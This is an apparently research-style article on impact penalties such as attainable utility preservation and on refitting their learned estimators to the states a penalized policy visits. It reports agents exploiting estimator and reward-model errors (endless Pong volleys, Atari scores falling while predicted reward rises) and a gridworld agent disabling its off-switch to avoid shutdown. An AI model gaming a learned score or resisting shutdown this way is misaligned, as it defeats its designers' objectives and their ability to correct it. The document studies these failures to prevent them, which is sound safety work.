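# Retraining power and impact estimators on the states a penalized policy reaches

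## What is an impact penalty, and why would its estimator go wrong?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward, in proportion to how much an action changes what the agent could go on to achieve. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards are hard to write down completely. A designer can easily reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but listing everything the robot should leave intact on the way is much harder. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give this example in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* and call such unneeded disruptions side effects. An impact penalty is meant to discourage side effects in general, without requiring a list of them.

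Researchers also use impact penalties to discourage AI systems from gaining unwanted control. According to Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives, so detecting when an AI system is amassing power requires a way to measure it. If power means the ability to achieve goals, a penalty on changes in that ability covers both the broken vase and the unwanted gain in control. In any environment of realistic size, however, a learned function has to estimate the penalty, and learned functions make errors.

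### States, policies and the Q-function

Reinforcement learning models the world as a set of states, with a set of actions the agent can take in each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the standard notation, in which s is a state, a is an action, r is a reward, and γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.97 a reward 23 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

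The Q-function scores actions by their long-run consequences. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines it as the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following a given policy thereafter. For the best possible policy, this is the optimal Q-function, and an agent that has it can act optimally by picking the highest-scoring action in every state. From here on, Q means the optimal Q-function except where a learned one is specified.

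Attainable utility is the highest expected discounted reward that an agent could collect from a state under a given reward function. It doesn't depend on what the agent actually does from that state. Every reward function has its own Q-function, including those the agent was never asked to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for reward function Rᵢ when the agent starts by taking action a in state s.

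### The penalized reward

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty out of these quantities and named the method attainable utility preservation. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a year later, the agent trains on

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Here R is the task reward. The sum runs over n auxiliary rewards R₁ to Rₙ, which are not the agent's task and serve only to measure how able it is to achieve other goals. The no-op is the action of doing nothing. Each term compares the agent's prospects for one auxiliary goal after acting with its prospects after standing still, and λ, a number of zero or more, sets how heavily the average change weighs against the task. (The 2019 version divides by a measure of the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary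 goals instead of by n.)

Suppose a household robot must deliver laundry. The short way runs through a vase and earns a task reward of 10; the way round earns 9 and changes nothing else. Treat each route as a single action and take four auxiliary rewards, with invented numbers:

| Auxiliary reward for | Q after no-op | Q after breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| an intact vase | 8 | 0 | 8 |
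| flowers on display | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a clean floor | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| folded towels | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Breaking one vase lowers three of the four values. The average change is 4.5, so the short way scores 10 − 4.5λ, and the robot prefers to go round when λ exceeds about 0.22.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to include what the designer actually cares about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random in the 2019 paper, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one of its small grid-shaped test worlds. They explain that the abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, so an action that ruins one objective usually ruins many, probably including the one the designer failed to write down.

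The absolute value bars in the formula make the penalty count gains in attainable utility as well as losses. The 2019 paper justifies this with the example of shutdown. An agent that is switched off can pursue nothing afterwards, so disabling the off-switch raises nearly all its attainable utilities above the no-op level. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In the paper's test, a planning agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, while a variant that penalized only decreases disabled it.

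The agent incurs only a small penalty for reversible actions, such as pushing a crate aside and then pushing it back. The 2020 paper proves that if the agent can move with certainty between two states in k steps each way, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97 and k = 1 this limit is 1, while the penalty for an irreversible change can reach about 33.

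The baseline is doing nothing (the no-op) because two alternatives create problems. Comparing the present with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted leads to offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back to be smashed, since the vase would have been smashed without the agent. Comparing each action with the no-op at every step removes that incentive, because the agent is penalized for each action only once. However, this assumes that inaction is harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that if an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, it will probably crash.

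Their survey also treats choosing λ as a separate difficulty. Side effects return if λ is too low, and the agent cannot do its job if λ is too high. Designers often start high and reduce λ until the agent does something useful, but the useful range can be narrow, and a fixed step can skip over it, so that an idle agent becomes an unsafe one.

Other measures could replace attainable utility. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state of the world, compared with the baseline. Empowerment, reviewed by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) in *Empowerment*, is the capacity of the information channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, in other words how much it can perceptibly influence. That definition does not involve goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a system can have high empowerment through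 influence over things that matter to no goal.

### Why a learned value holds only near its data

In a world of a few dozen states, an agent can learn every Qᵢ almost exactly. Q-learning, the classic method, keeps a table with an entry for every state-action pair and corrects the entries from experience. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that Q-learning converges to the true values if the agent visits every pair infinitely often. The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game with billions of states, where no agent comes close to meeting that condition. A neural network therefore has to predict Qᵢ for states that were not in its training data, and Turner and colleagues call the learned function "a stand-in" for the optimal one. Bista lists the assumption that convergence in tables carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

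Training adjusts a network's parameters until its predictions match the targets in the training data. This doesn't directly reduce its error on other inputs, where its output depends on how it happens to extend the pattern it has fitted. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) called the resulting problem extrapolation error and traced it to a mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those the current policy visits. Without enough data near a given state and action, the estimate there can be arbitrarily bad.

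The errors also spread between states. Q-learning computes the target for one state from the network's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) describes how an error at an unfamiliar action passes back, discounted, into the values of the states that lead to it, where it adds to any error already there. The network's estimate for a familiar state can therefore be wrong because its estimate for a later state is wrong.

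There is some indirect evidence that this matters for impact penalties. When Turner and colleagues built auxiliary rewards from richer encodings of the SafeLife screen, the rewards were harder to learn and side effects increased in most settings. They wrote that this was "presumably" due to poorly learned auxiliary Q-functions, but did not compare the learned values with true ones. Salge and colleagues remark that the quality of an agent's world model can likewise skew its estimate of its own empowerment.

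The penalty is a difference between two predictions, so it is still correct if the network overrates the whole situation by the same amount whether or not the agent acts. The error does harm when the predictions miss what the action changed. If the laundry robot's training data contained no broken vases, for example, the network might predict values of 7, 5, 9 and 7 after the collision, close to those for an ordinary room. The average change would then be 0.5 instead of 4.5. With λ = 0.5, the short way would appear to score 9.75, against 9 for the way round, so the robot would go the short way and hit the vase, even though that route's true score is 7.75.

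### Why the policy ends up where the penalty is too low

An error of this kind would be tolerable if the policy encountered it only by chance, but training makes encountering it much more likely. Let P(a) be the true penalty on an action, with λ included, and let P(a) + e(a) be the estimate, so that e is the error. Training then maximizes R(a) − P(a) − e(a), and a negative e works exactly like extra reward. Between two actions with equal R(a) − P(a), training favors the one whose penalty the estimator understates more.

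This holds even for an unbiased estimator. Let R(a) − P(a) be the true score, and suppose that for every action, e(a) averages zero over all the estimators that training might have produced. The policy picks the action with the highest estimated score. On average, that estimated score is at least as high as the best true score, because the maximum of several noisy numbers is, on average, at least as large as any one of them. The chosen action's true score cannot exceed the best true score, so its estimated score is on average at least as high as its true score, and the error at the chosen action averages zero or less. An estimator that is unbiased for every action fixed in advance can therefore underestimate the penalty, on average, for the action that the policy selects.

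Q-learning researchers have known about this effect for decades. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) credits its first investigation to Thrun and Schwartz in 1993 and shows that estimation errors of any kind can produce the upward bias. In its simplest case, m actions have equal value and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is a third for two actions and about 0.82 for ten, so the bias grows with the number of actions. It also grows with the spread of the errors, which, according to *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), may be far greater for states and actions that are poorly represented in the data. Maximization therefore favours unfamiliar states and actions, and among them those where the task reward is high and the estimated penalty happens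 to be low.

Those papers concern Q-values that the agent maximizes directly. Applying their result to a penalty that the designer subtracts is an inference, and the absolute value in the formula complicates it. An estimated penalty cannot fall below zero, so the estimator cannot understate a penalty by more than its true size. Large understatements are therefore possible only for actions with large true penalties, which are the actions the penalty exists to prevent. For a harmless action, whose true penalty is zero, errors can only raise the estimate. The assumption that errors average zero thus fails for harmless actions, and the resulting bias makes them look worse relative to harmful ones.

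The effect can compound over many steps, because a policy that reaches a region with an understated penalty can stay there and collect the mistaken bonus at each step. Something similar happened with learned rewards. Turner and colleagues cite an agent from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work that exploited a learned reward predictor by volleying a Pong ball indefinitely. This pattern is called overoptimization, in which continued training against a learned score raises the score while the true objective falls.

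Raising λ is a poor fix because it also increases every correctly estimated penalty by the same factor. In the laundry example, λ would have to exceed 2 to deter the robot with the faulty estimate, nine times the value that suffices with a correct one. In SafeLife, policies trained with a large enough λ stopped moving entirely. Another option is to restrict the policy to actions that the training data cover, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* proposes for Q-learning, but this limits the agent to what was recorded beforehand.

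### The proposed remedy

The alternative is to bring the data to the policy. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning survives its own optimism: an agent that overrates an action tries it, records what happens and corrects the estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed set of data has no such correction, and the results can be catastrophic. A frozen estimator, one that the designer trains once and leaves unchanged while the policy trains against it, is in the second position. Giving more weight to the old data does not help either, since, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) observes, no reweighting can reconstruct states and actions that the data lack. The remedy restores the correction by hand, in four steps:

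1. Run the penalized policy, meaning the agent's behaviour after training on task reward minus penalty, and collect the states it visits.
2. Relabel those states, which means computing a fresh and more trustworthy value of attainable utility for each.
3. Retrain the estimator with the new values.
4. Train the policy again, against the retrained estimator.

One pass through these steps is a refitting round. After the first round, the laundry robot's estimator has been trained on data that include a broken vase and values it correctly, so the short route no longer looks attractive. But the new policy again comes from maximizing over an estimator, which now has different errors. The best-looking route might now cross a glass table, and the data contain no broken tables. The loop might reach a stable point, where another round would change neither the estimator nor the policy, or each new policy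 might exploit a new error. Which happens, and under what conditions?

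## How have published impact penalties trained their estimators?

Published impact penalties have used estimators that either keep learning or are frozen after initial training. In the 2019 paper on attainable utility preservation, the auxiliary Q-functions kept learning from the states the agent visited while it learned its task. In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues trained an auxiliary network first, then froze it while the policy trained against it for millions of steps. Continuous learning has been proven to converge, but only in worlds small enough for the Q-values to fit in a table. The frozen network reduced side effects in a far larger world, though by amounts that varied widely between tasks.

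### Learning the values alongside the policy

The 2019 agent lives in gridworlds, small worlds made of square cells. It keeps one table of values for each auxiliary reward and one more for the penalized reward. After every step it corrects all of them with the same rule. If the agent took action a in state s and arrived in s′, then for each table i Turner and colleagues compute

target = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

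Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α · (target − Qᵢ(s, a))

The learning rate α is the share of the gap between a table entry and its target that one update closes. Suppose an entry is 90, the auxiliary reward for the step is 0.4, and the best entry for the next state is 100. With γ = 0.996, the target is 0.4 + 0.996 × 100 = 100, so the entry moves to 95 if α is 0.5 and to 100 if α is 1. For the penalized table, the reward in the target is the task reward minus the penalty, which the agent computes from the current auxiliary tables.

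A single step therefore updates every table. This works because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best behaviour from data that some other behaviour produced. Its target uses the highest-valued entry for the next state, whatever the agent does there.

In each trial the researchers drew 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The agent moved at random for 4,000 episodes. For the next 2,000 it was 0.2-greedy, acting at random a fifth of the time and otherwise taking the action with the highest value in the penalized table. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, so a run took at most 120,000 steps. The worlds had dozens of states and five actions.

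If all entries in a table start out equal, every action in an unvisited state, including the no-op, has the same value, so the estimated penalty there is zero whatever the action would really do. The random episodes fill in most of these gaps before the penalty begins to affect the agent's behavior. In the later episodes, most updates go to the states that the penalized policy prefers, which amounts to a very small refitting round after every step, with bootstrapping in place of relabeling.

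The agent avoided the side effect in four of the five test worlds. It failed in the one with an off-switch, where the episode ends early unless the agent disables the switch within two steps. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250, and doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step has a value of 249. The penalty is the difference of 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down, which differ by 250. Perfect Q-values give the same penalty, so estimation error did not cause the failure and refitting would not fix it.

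Turner and colleagues corrected this by giving a planning agent a perfect model of the world. The planner compared waiting throughout with acting and then waiting until the ninth step. It passed all five tests using auxiliary values from tables that the other agent had already learned, so relying on a frozen estimator built from another policy's experience apparently did no harm. In a world of a few dozen states, 6,000 episodes can cover nearly everything a new policy might do.

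In the world where the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner, results were best with γ near 0.996 and worsened as γ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute the decline to the extra experience that the auxiliary Q-functions need when γ is that high.

### What the convergence proof requires

The 2019 paper includes a theorem that the Q-function for the penalized reward converges with probability 1. The proof has three steps:

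1. Ordinary Q-learning converges for each auxiliary reward. With 30 auxiliary rewards, the penalty combines 60 table entries, 30 for the action and 30 for the no-op. Once every entry is within ε/60 of its final value, the summed penalty is within ε of its own.
2. The penalty therefore converges. The authors assume that the term by which the 2019 version divides it also converges and stays above zero, so the penalized reward converges too.
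3. Q-learning on a reward that is nearly correct ends up with values that are nearly correct. To bring the values within ε, the proof needs the reward to settle within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its limit.

The factor 1 − γ in the third step shows how much a flawed penalty can change long-run values. A penalty error of δ at every time step can change a value by as much as δ/(1 − γ), which is 250δ when γ is 0.996.

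The argument works because the penalized reward depends on the auxiliary tables, but the auxiliary updates don't depend on the penalty or the penalized table. The policy affects the auxiliary tables only by determining which entries are updated. If every entry is updated infinitely often, that effect disappears in the limit, so the policy cannot keep exploiting the estimator's errors.

The proof of this requires a finite number of states and actions, a separate entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to every pair. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. Exploration must decrease toward zero but never stop. The experiment did not strictly meet these conditions, since it kept the learning rate α at 1 and exploration at 0.2 until the end. The constant learning rate probably did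 no harm, because the gridworlds are deterministic and the updates had no random noise to average out.

A neural network does not meet the central condition, because it has no separate entry for each state, and an update for one state changes its predictions for others. Other conditions might be able to replace the table, but that is a question for the general theory of such loops.

### Relative reachability: values built from observed transitions

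Krakovna and colleagues also updated their estimates while the agent learned, but with a different rule. Their reachability table starts with every state reachable only from itself. When the agent moves from s to s′, they link every state known to lead to s with every state known to be reachable from s′, and keep the shortest route for each pair. For attainable utility, they set the value of a state x under an auxiliary reward u to u(x) plus the discounted value of a state y that the agent has reached from x, if that sum is higher than the old value.

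This rule can only raise values, so it assumes a deterministic world. If x led to y only one time in ten, a single transition from x to y would raise the value of x as though x always led to y, and no later update would lower it.

The rule also produces predictable errors. A newly discovered state has no known exits, so the agent seems to have lost access to almost everything by entering it, and the penalty is too high. When the agent knows little about the state the no-op would have led to, it seems to have had little to lose, and the penalty is too low. Further exploration corrects both errors. Krakovna and colleagues reduced the rate of random action from 1 to 0 over 9,000 episodes and kept it at 0 for the last 1,000.

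Even these small tables did not always converge. The paper omitted the undiscounted version of attainable utility because of convergence issues, and suggested the same possible cause for one discounted version avoiding offsetting in some runs. It also used a perfect simulator to find the results of the no-op, so only part of each comparison depended on the agent's experience.

### A frozen network in SafeLife

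In SafeLife the agent moves through a large grid of living and dead cells whose patterns evolve by fixed rules. Turner and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks there. They also replaced the randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, which would have taken far too much experience to learn, with the output of an encoder. The encoder is a network that learns to compress each screen into very few numbers, in the default setting just one. That number is the only auxiliary reward. Training then had three phases:

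| Steps | Source of the actions | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | Random choice | The encoder |
| Next 1 million | A policy that pursues the auxiliary reward | That policy and the auxiliary Q-network |
| Last 3.9 million | The penalized policy | The penalized policy only |

In the last phase, the weight λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. The policy first learns the task almost without a penalty and then gradually has to complete it with fewer side effects. Turner and colleagues warn that if λ is large too early, the agent will avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

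The auxiliary network thus learned only from states that its own policy visited. That policy was trained to maximize the encoder's output, which gave it no particular reason to build or clear cells in the places where the task later led the penalized policy. The training data was separate because both policies used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO improves a policy with data that the same policy has just collected, and cannot easily use one policy's steps to train another.

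PPO's value function predicts what the current policy will earn, whereas attainable utility is what the best policy could earn. The auxiliary network therefore approximated attainable utility only to the extent that the auxiliary policy had become good at its goal. Turner and colleagues also gave the network a shrunken image of the screen containing only brightness values, so more training data could not teach it about differences missing from that image.

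The pseudocode in the 2020 paper's appendix seems closer to refitting. Read literally, its outer loop alternates between the auxiliary phase and the penalized phase. But the main text describes the auxiliary network as fixed during the last 3.9 million steps, and the step counts support the main text. The outer loop would run about 4.9 million times with 4.9 million steps per pass, or about 24 trillion steps in all, while the reported budget is 5 million. Even a working outer loop would not have been the refitting loop, because the pseudocode trains the auxiliary network only on the auxiliary policy's own actions.

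Turner and colleagues suggest that future work could use an off-policy method to train the auxiliary values and the penalized policy together, and note that training auxiliary networks separately may be resource-intensive. They also propose learning the advantage over inaction, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op), directly instead of learning the two values. The penalty depends only on this difference, so the network would no longer have to predict two large numbers accurately to get a small one right.

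### How well the frozen network worked

The researchers compared the penalized agent with a PPO agent trained on the task reward alone. In the "append" tasks the agent builds grey cells in marked areas, and in the "prune" task it removes red ones. Neither task reward depends on the green cells. The side-effect score measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern typically adds 4.

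| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher |
| append-spawn (new cells appear at random) | 39% | 111% |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about equal |

The figures come after 5 million steps, except on append-still, where all agents trained for an extra million. Side effects were lower than PPO's on every task, so training against a frozen network for 3.9 million steps did not cancel the benefit of the penalty. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view of frozen estimators. It is weaker than it looks, however, because λ rose a hundredfold over the same steps, and the increasing weight could have hidden a growing error.

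The reduction of only a quarter on prune-still-easy is harder to interpret. A simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value, with no learned estimator, left fewer side effects on both prune-still-easy and append-still, so fewer were possible, though it also earned less reward. The gap could be due to errors in the frozen network, an auxiliary reward that happened to depend little on green cells, or a value of λ that was too low. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, the task with the best result.

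Their tests with more levels give indirect evidence on this question. By default, the agent trained on eight levels, and the researchers measured its performance on the same eight. The auxiliary network's million training steps came to about 125,000 per level. With 32 levels it had about 31,000 per level, and in the most demanding setting every episode took place in a new level. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, as one would expect if the network's values were accurate only near its training data. But for each number of levels, even the worst version of the penalty led to fewer side effects than PPO. The researchers suspect that the encoder caused the increase, because a single number may not be enough to describe many levels, and a noisy auxiliary reward makes the penalty less meaningful. They did not compare learned values with true ones, so these explanations remain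 untested.

The penalty may also have helped for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. On append-still-easy, the penalized agent learned faster than PPO once its own training began. Turner and colleagues hypothesize that the penalty acted as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides learning toward the task. Side-effect scores alone are therefore not enough to judge how accurate the estimator was.

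### Later methods

In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) also used SafeLife and came closest to a refitting loop. They trained two agents in parallel. A safety agent learned to minimize SafeLife's own measure of side effects, while a task agent learned its task and was penalized when its action probabilities differed from the safety agent's. The safety agent kept learning throughout, but only from its own trajectories in its own copies of the environment, not from the states the task agent reached.

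In a second version, the researchers trained the safety agent on one task and reused it on others without further updates. In the levels without random change, this frozen agent did about as well as one trained alongside the task agent. But neither safety agent had learned from the task agent's states, so the comparison doesn't test refitting. The scores for both versions are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each policy every 100,000 steps on a fixed set of 100 levels and kept the best checkpoint, which tends to select lucky results.

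Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) also use a fixed estimator in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They train it only on recorded data and freeze it after a million updates. They define a state's empowerment as the largest possible mutual information between a randomly chosen skill, one of 50 numbered behaviours, and the state the agent later occupies. Empowerment is therefore high where different skills lead to recognizably different places. During training, one network learns where each skill would lead, while a policy learns to make the skills lead to different places. The training also rewards actions close to the recorded ones.

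They then use it to guide a new agent's exploration in the same environment, giving the agent a bonus for actions that lead to states with high estimated empowerment. The bonus improved performance over the standard agent in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and made little difference in the others. They never train the estimator on the new agent's experience.

Garg and colleagues write that when earlier empowerment methods learn online, fresh data corrects the errors in their models, but with fixed data those errors bias the estimate. They adapted four such methods to recorded data. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, and another gave values with virtually no upper limit. Their own estimator gave sensible maps, with low values in a maze's dead ends and high values at its junctions. They checked these maps only by eye, because computing true empowerment over all policies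 is intractable in these environments.

Estimator errors also do less harm in an exploration bonus than in a penalty. If the estimator overrates a state, the agent wastes some time there, and Garg and colleagues reduce the bonus to zero halfway through training. A penalty has to stay in force until the end, and understating it does more harm than wasting time.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises or lowers the penalty's weight after each observed outcome but keeps the functions that score the actions fixed.

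### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run the refitting loop on an impact or power penalty, which would mean collecting the states a penalized policy reaches, recomputing attainable utility or empowerment there, and training the estimator and the policy again. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the gridworld and SafeLife studies. Its other chapters treat side effects as a game between a human and an AI and prove theorems about power-seeking, and none is devoted to retraining the estimator. Two arXiv searches, one over all years and one from 2025 onward, found no experiment that runs the loop. The searches did not cover penalties based on a learned measure of reversibility, or methods that limit power among several agents, so one may exist in those areas.

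The searches did not find even a simple comparison of a frozen network with a refitted one under the same penalty. The gridworld agents show that an estimator can keep up with its policy when a table holds every state, and the SafeLife agents show that a frozen network can be useful. Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle, since one penalized SafeLife run took Turner and colleagues about eight GPU-hours, compared with six for PPO. Trustworthy values of attainable utility to train on would be harder to obtain. The experimental evidence on refitting therefore has to come from similar loops, chiefly those in which researchers retrain a learned reward model on what its own policy produces. Results from those loops carry over only in part, because a reward model scores behaviour directly, whereas an impact penalty is a difference between two predicted values.

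## How does the refitting loop run, step by step?

The refitting loop alternates between training the estimator and training the policy. In the pseudocode below, E is the estimator, π is the policy, D is the estimator's training data, and k is the round number.

```
train E₀ on an initial dataset D
train π₁ on: task reward − λ · penalty computed from E₀

for k = 1, 2, 3, ...
    run πₖ and record every pair (s, a) that it visits
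    choose a sample of those pairs
    for each sampled (s, a) and each auxiliary reward Rᵢ
        compute fresh values of Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, no-op)
    stop if the fresh values give the same penalties as Eₖ₋₁
    add the fresh values to D
    train Eₖ on D
    train πₖ₊₁ on: task reward − λ · penalty computed from Eₖ
```

The first two lines alone describe the SafeLife method of Turner and colleagues, which freezes the estimator after its initial training. The remaining lines add the loop, which stops when the fresh values match the penalties that the policy trained against. Retraining would then change nothing, so the estimator and the policy form a stable point. With neural networks, the values can only match within some tolerance.

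The designer still has to decide which visited pairs to relabel, how much old data to keep, and whether to train each new policy from scratch. Researchers who built similar loops for other purposes had to make the same decisions.

### Earlier loops of the same kind

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can fail when all the training data come from the expert. After one mistake, the policy may land in a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. If the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

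DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) runs the current policy, records what the expert would have done in each state it visits, adds these answers to all the earlier data, and trains the next policy on the combined data. It was tested on steering a car in a racing game and on playing Super Mario Bros. The refitting loop has the same structure but a harder problem, because training pushes a penalized policy toward the estimator's errors, whereas a DAgger policy reaches unfamiliar states by accident.

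*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar loop to a learned reward. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is exp(S₁)/(exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)). While the agent trains to maximize the predicted reward, people compare clips of its recent behavior and the predictor trains on those comparisons. Simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

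Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting every comparison at the start of training. The predictor then learned only part of the true reward, because the agent moved on to situations that the early comparisons did not cover. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent trains.

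A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested a frozen reward predictor more directly. They trained agents on nine Atari games from human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons, always preferring the clip with the higher game score. They then froze the predictor from the best run of each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a finished predictor should have made the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising sharply while the game score fell.

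When comparisons continued during training, the annotator could mark a loophole as bad once the agent was using it often. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward predictor was frozen. With continued feedback, the score still sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors. The frozen test also used a new agent whose behavior had never contributed to the predictor's training data, so the results don't separate the effect of freezing the predictor from the effect of changing the agent.

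Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, built a research program on the method, aiming to make agents behave as their users intend. The user teaches a reward model what to achieve, and reinforcement learning works out how to achieve it. They counted side effects and interference with an off-switch among the problems that a sufficiently accurate reward model should remove. Their proposal was thus an alternative to a separate impact penalty, though both depend on a learned function that the agent might exploit. Citing the Atari results, they recommended training the reward model in parallel with the agent. They stressed that carrying out their proposal would not guarantee alignment. They considered it arguably one of the biggest open questions, and possibly the approach's greatest weakness, whether a better reward model can stop agents from exploiting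 its errors in practice.

### Which visited states to relabel

The simplest rule is to sample uniformly from the pairs the policy visited. The estimator then becomes most accurate where the policy spends most of its time, but an impact penalty often depends on a few rare steps. For example, the whole penalty for breaking a vase falls on the step when it breaks.

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, one of which breaks a vase, and the designer relabels 10 random steps from each of 100 episodes. Each episode's sample has a 1% chance of including the collision, so there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 relabeled pairs includes one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The retrained estimator would then be as wrong about vases as before, but the stopping test would still pass because it uses only the sampled pairs.

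Christiano and colleagues tried to find informative cases by training three reward predictors on different random samples of the data. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent people the ones on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement did not improve on uniform sampling and slowed down training, so they chose clips at random. Disagreement can also miss errors that the estimators share. If none of the three has seen a broken vase, all three may predict the same small penalty.

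An untested alternative is to favor pairs that the current policy visits often and the previous one rarely visited. These should include any pairs where the policy has started to exploit a new error. In a simulator, the designer could also look for steps that cannot be undone, since those can have the largest penalties.

The number of labels per round also matters. In both Atari studies, labeling was heaviest at the start and then slowed. Christiano and colleagues halved the labeling rate whenever the number of training steps doubled, to get a good predictor early while still adapting to new states. That schedule suits a policy that changes gradually. If the designer restarts the policy in every round, a late policy can move to a completely different region, so late rounds may need as many labels as early ones.

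### Why the no-op needs fresh values too

When the policy breaks the vase, its trajectory doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had waited. The loop needs to relabel the no-op as well as the action the policy took, because the penalty is the difference between their values and an error in either distorts it equally.

Relabeling only one side can fail. Suppose the laundry robot's designer relabels only the collision, and the retrained network correctly predicts values of 0, 0, 5 and 7 after it. The same network also predicts the values after waiting from the same state, so training that lowers the predictions for the collision can also lower those for waiting. If the predictions for waiting fell from the true 8, 6, 9 and 7 to 2, 2, 6 and 7, the average change would be 1.25 instead of 4.5. With λ = 0.5, the route through the vase would appear to score about 9.4, against 9 for the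 way round, so the robot would still hit the vase even though the predictions for the collision are correct.

The penalty is too low for actions that destroy options if the estimator undervalues the no-op, and too low for actions that gain options, such as disabling an off-switch, if it overvalues the no-op. A designer therefore cannot make the penalty safe by shifting the no-op values in one direction.

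Every sampled pair needs two fresh values per auxiliary reward. An estimator that predicts the difference directly would need only one training target per reward, but the designer would still have to compute both values to get that target. The planning agent of Turner and colleagues, which catches delayed effects, compares two states several steps ahead. A policy that keeps acting visits neither state, so both must come from a simulator or a model of the world.

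Reward learning does not require returning the world to a chosen state. Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could do this, so the two clips in a comparison generally began from different states. An impact penalty needs two values for the same state, so its labels are harder to obtain than a human's choice between clips.

### All past data or only the latest

DAgger and the loop of Ibarz and colleagues keep every label so that later training doesn't undo earlier corrections. For example, a robot might break a vase in the first round and a glass table in the second. If the third estimator trains only on the second round's data, which contains no vases, it may go back to predicting a small penalty for breaking one. The policy could then alternate between breaking vases and breaking tables forever.

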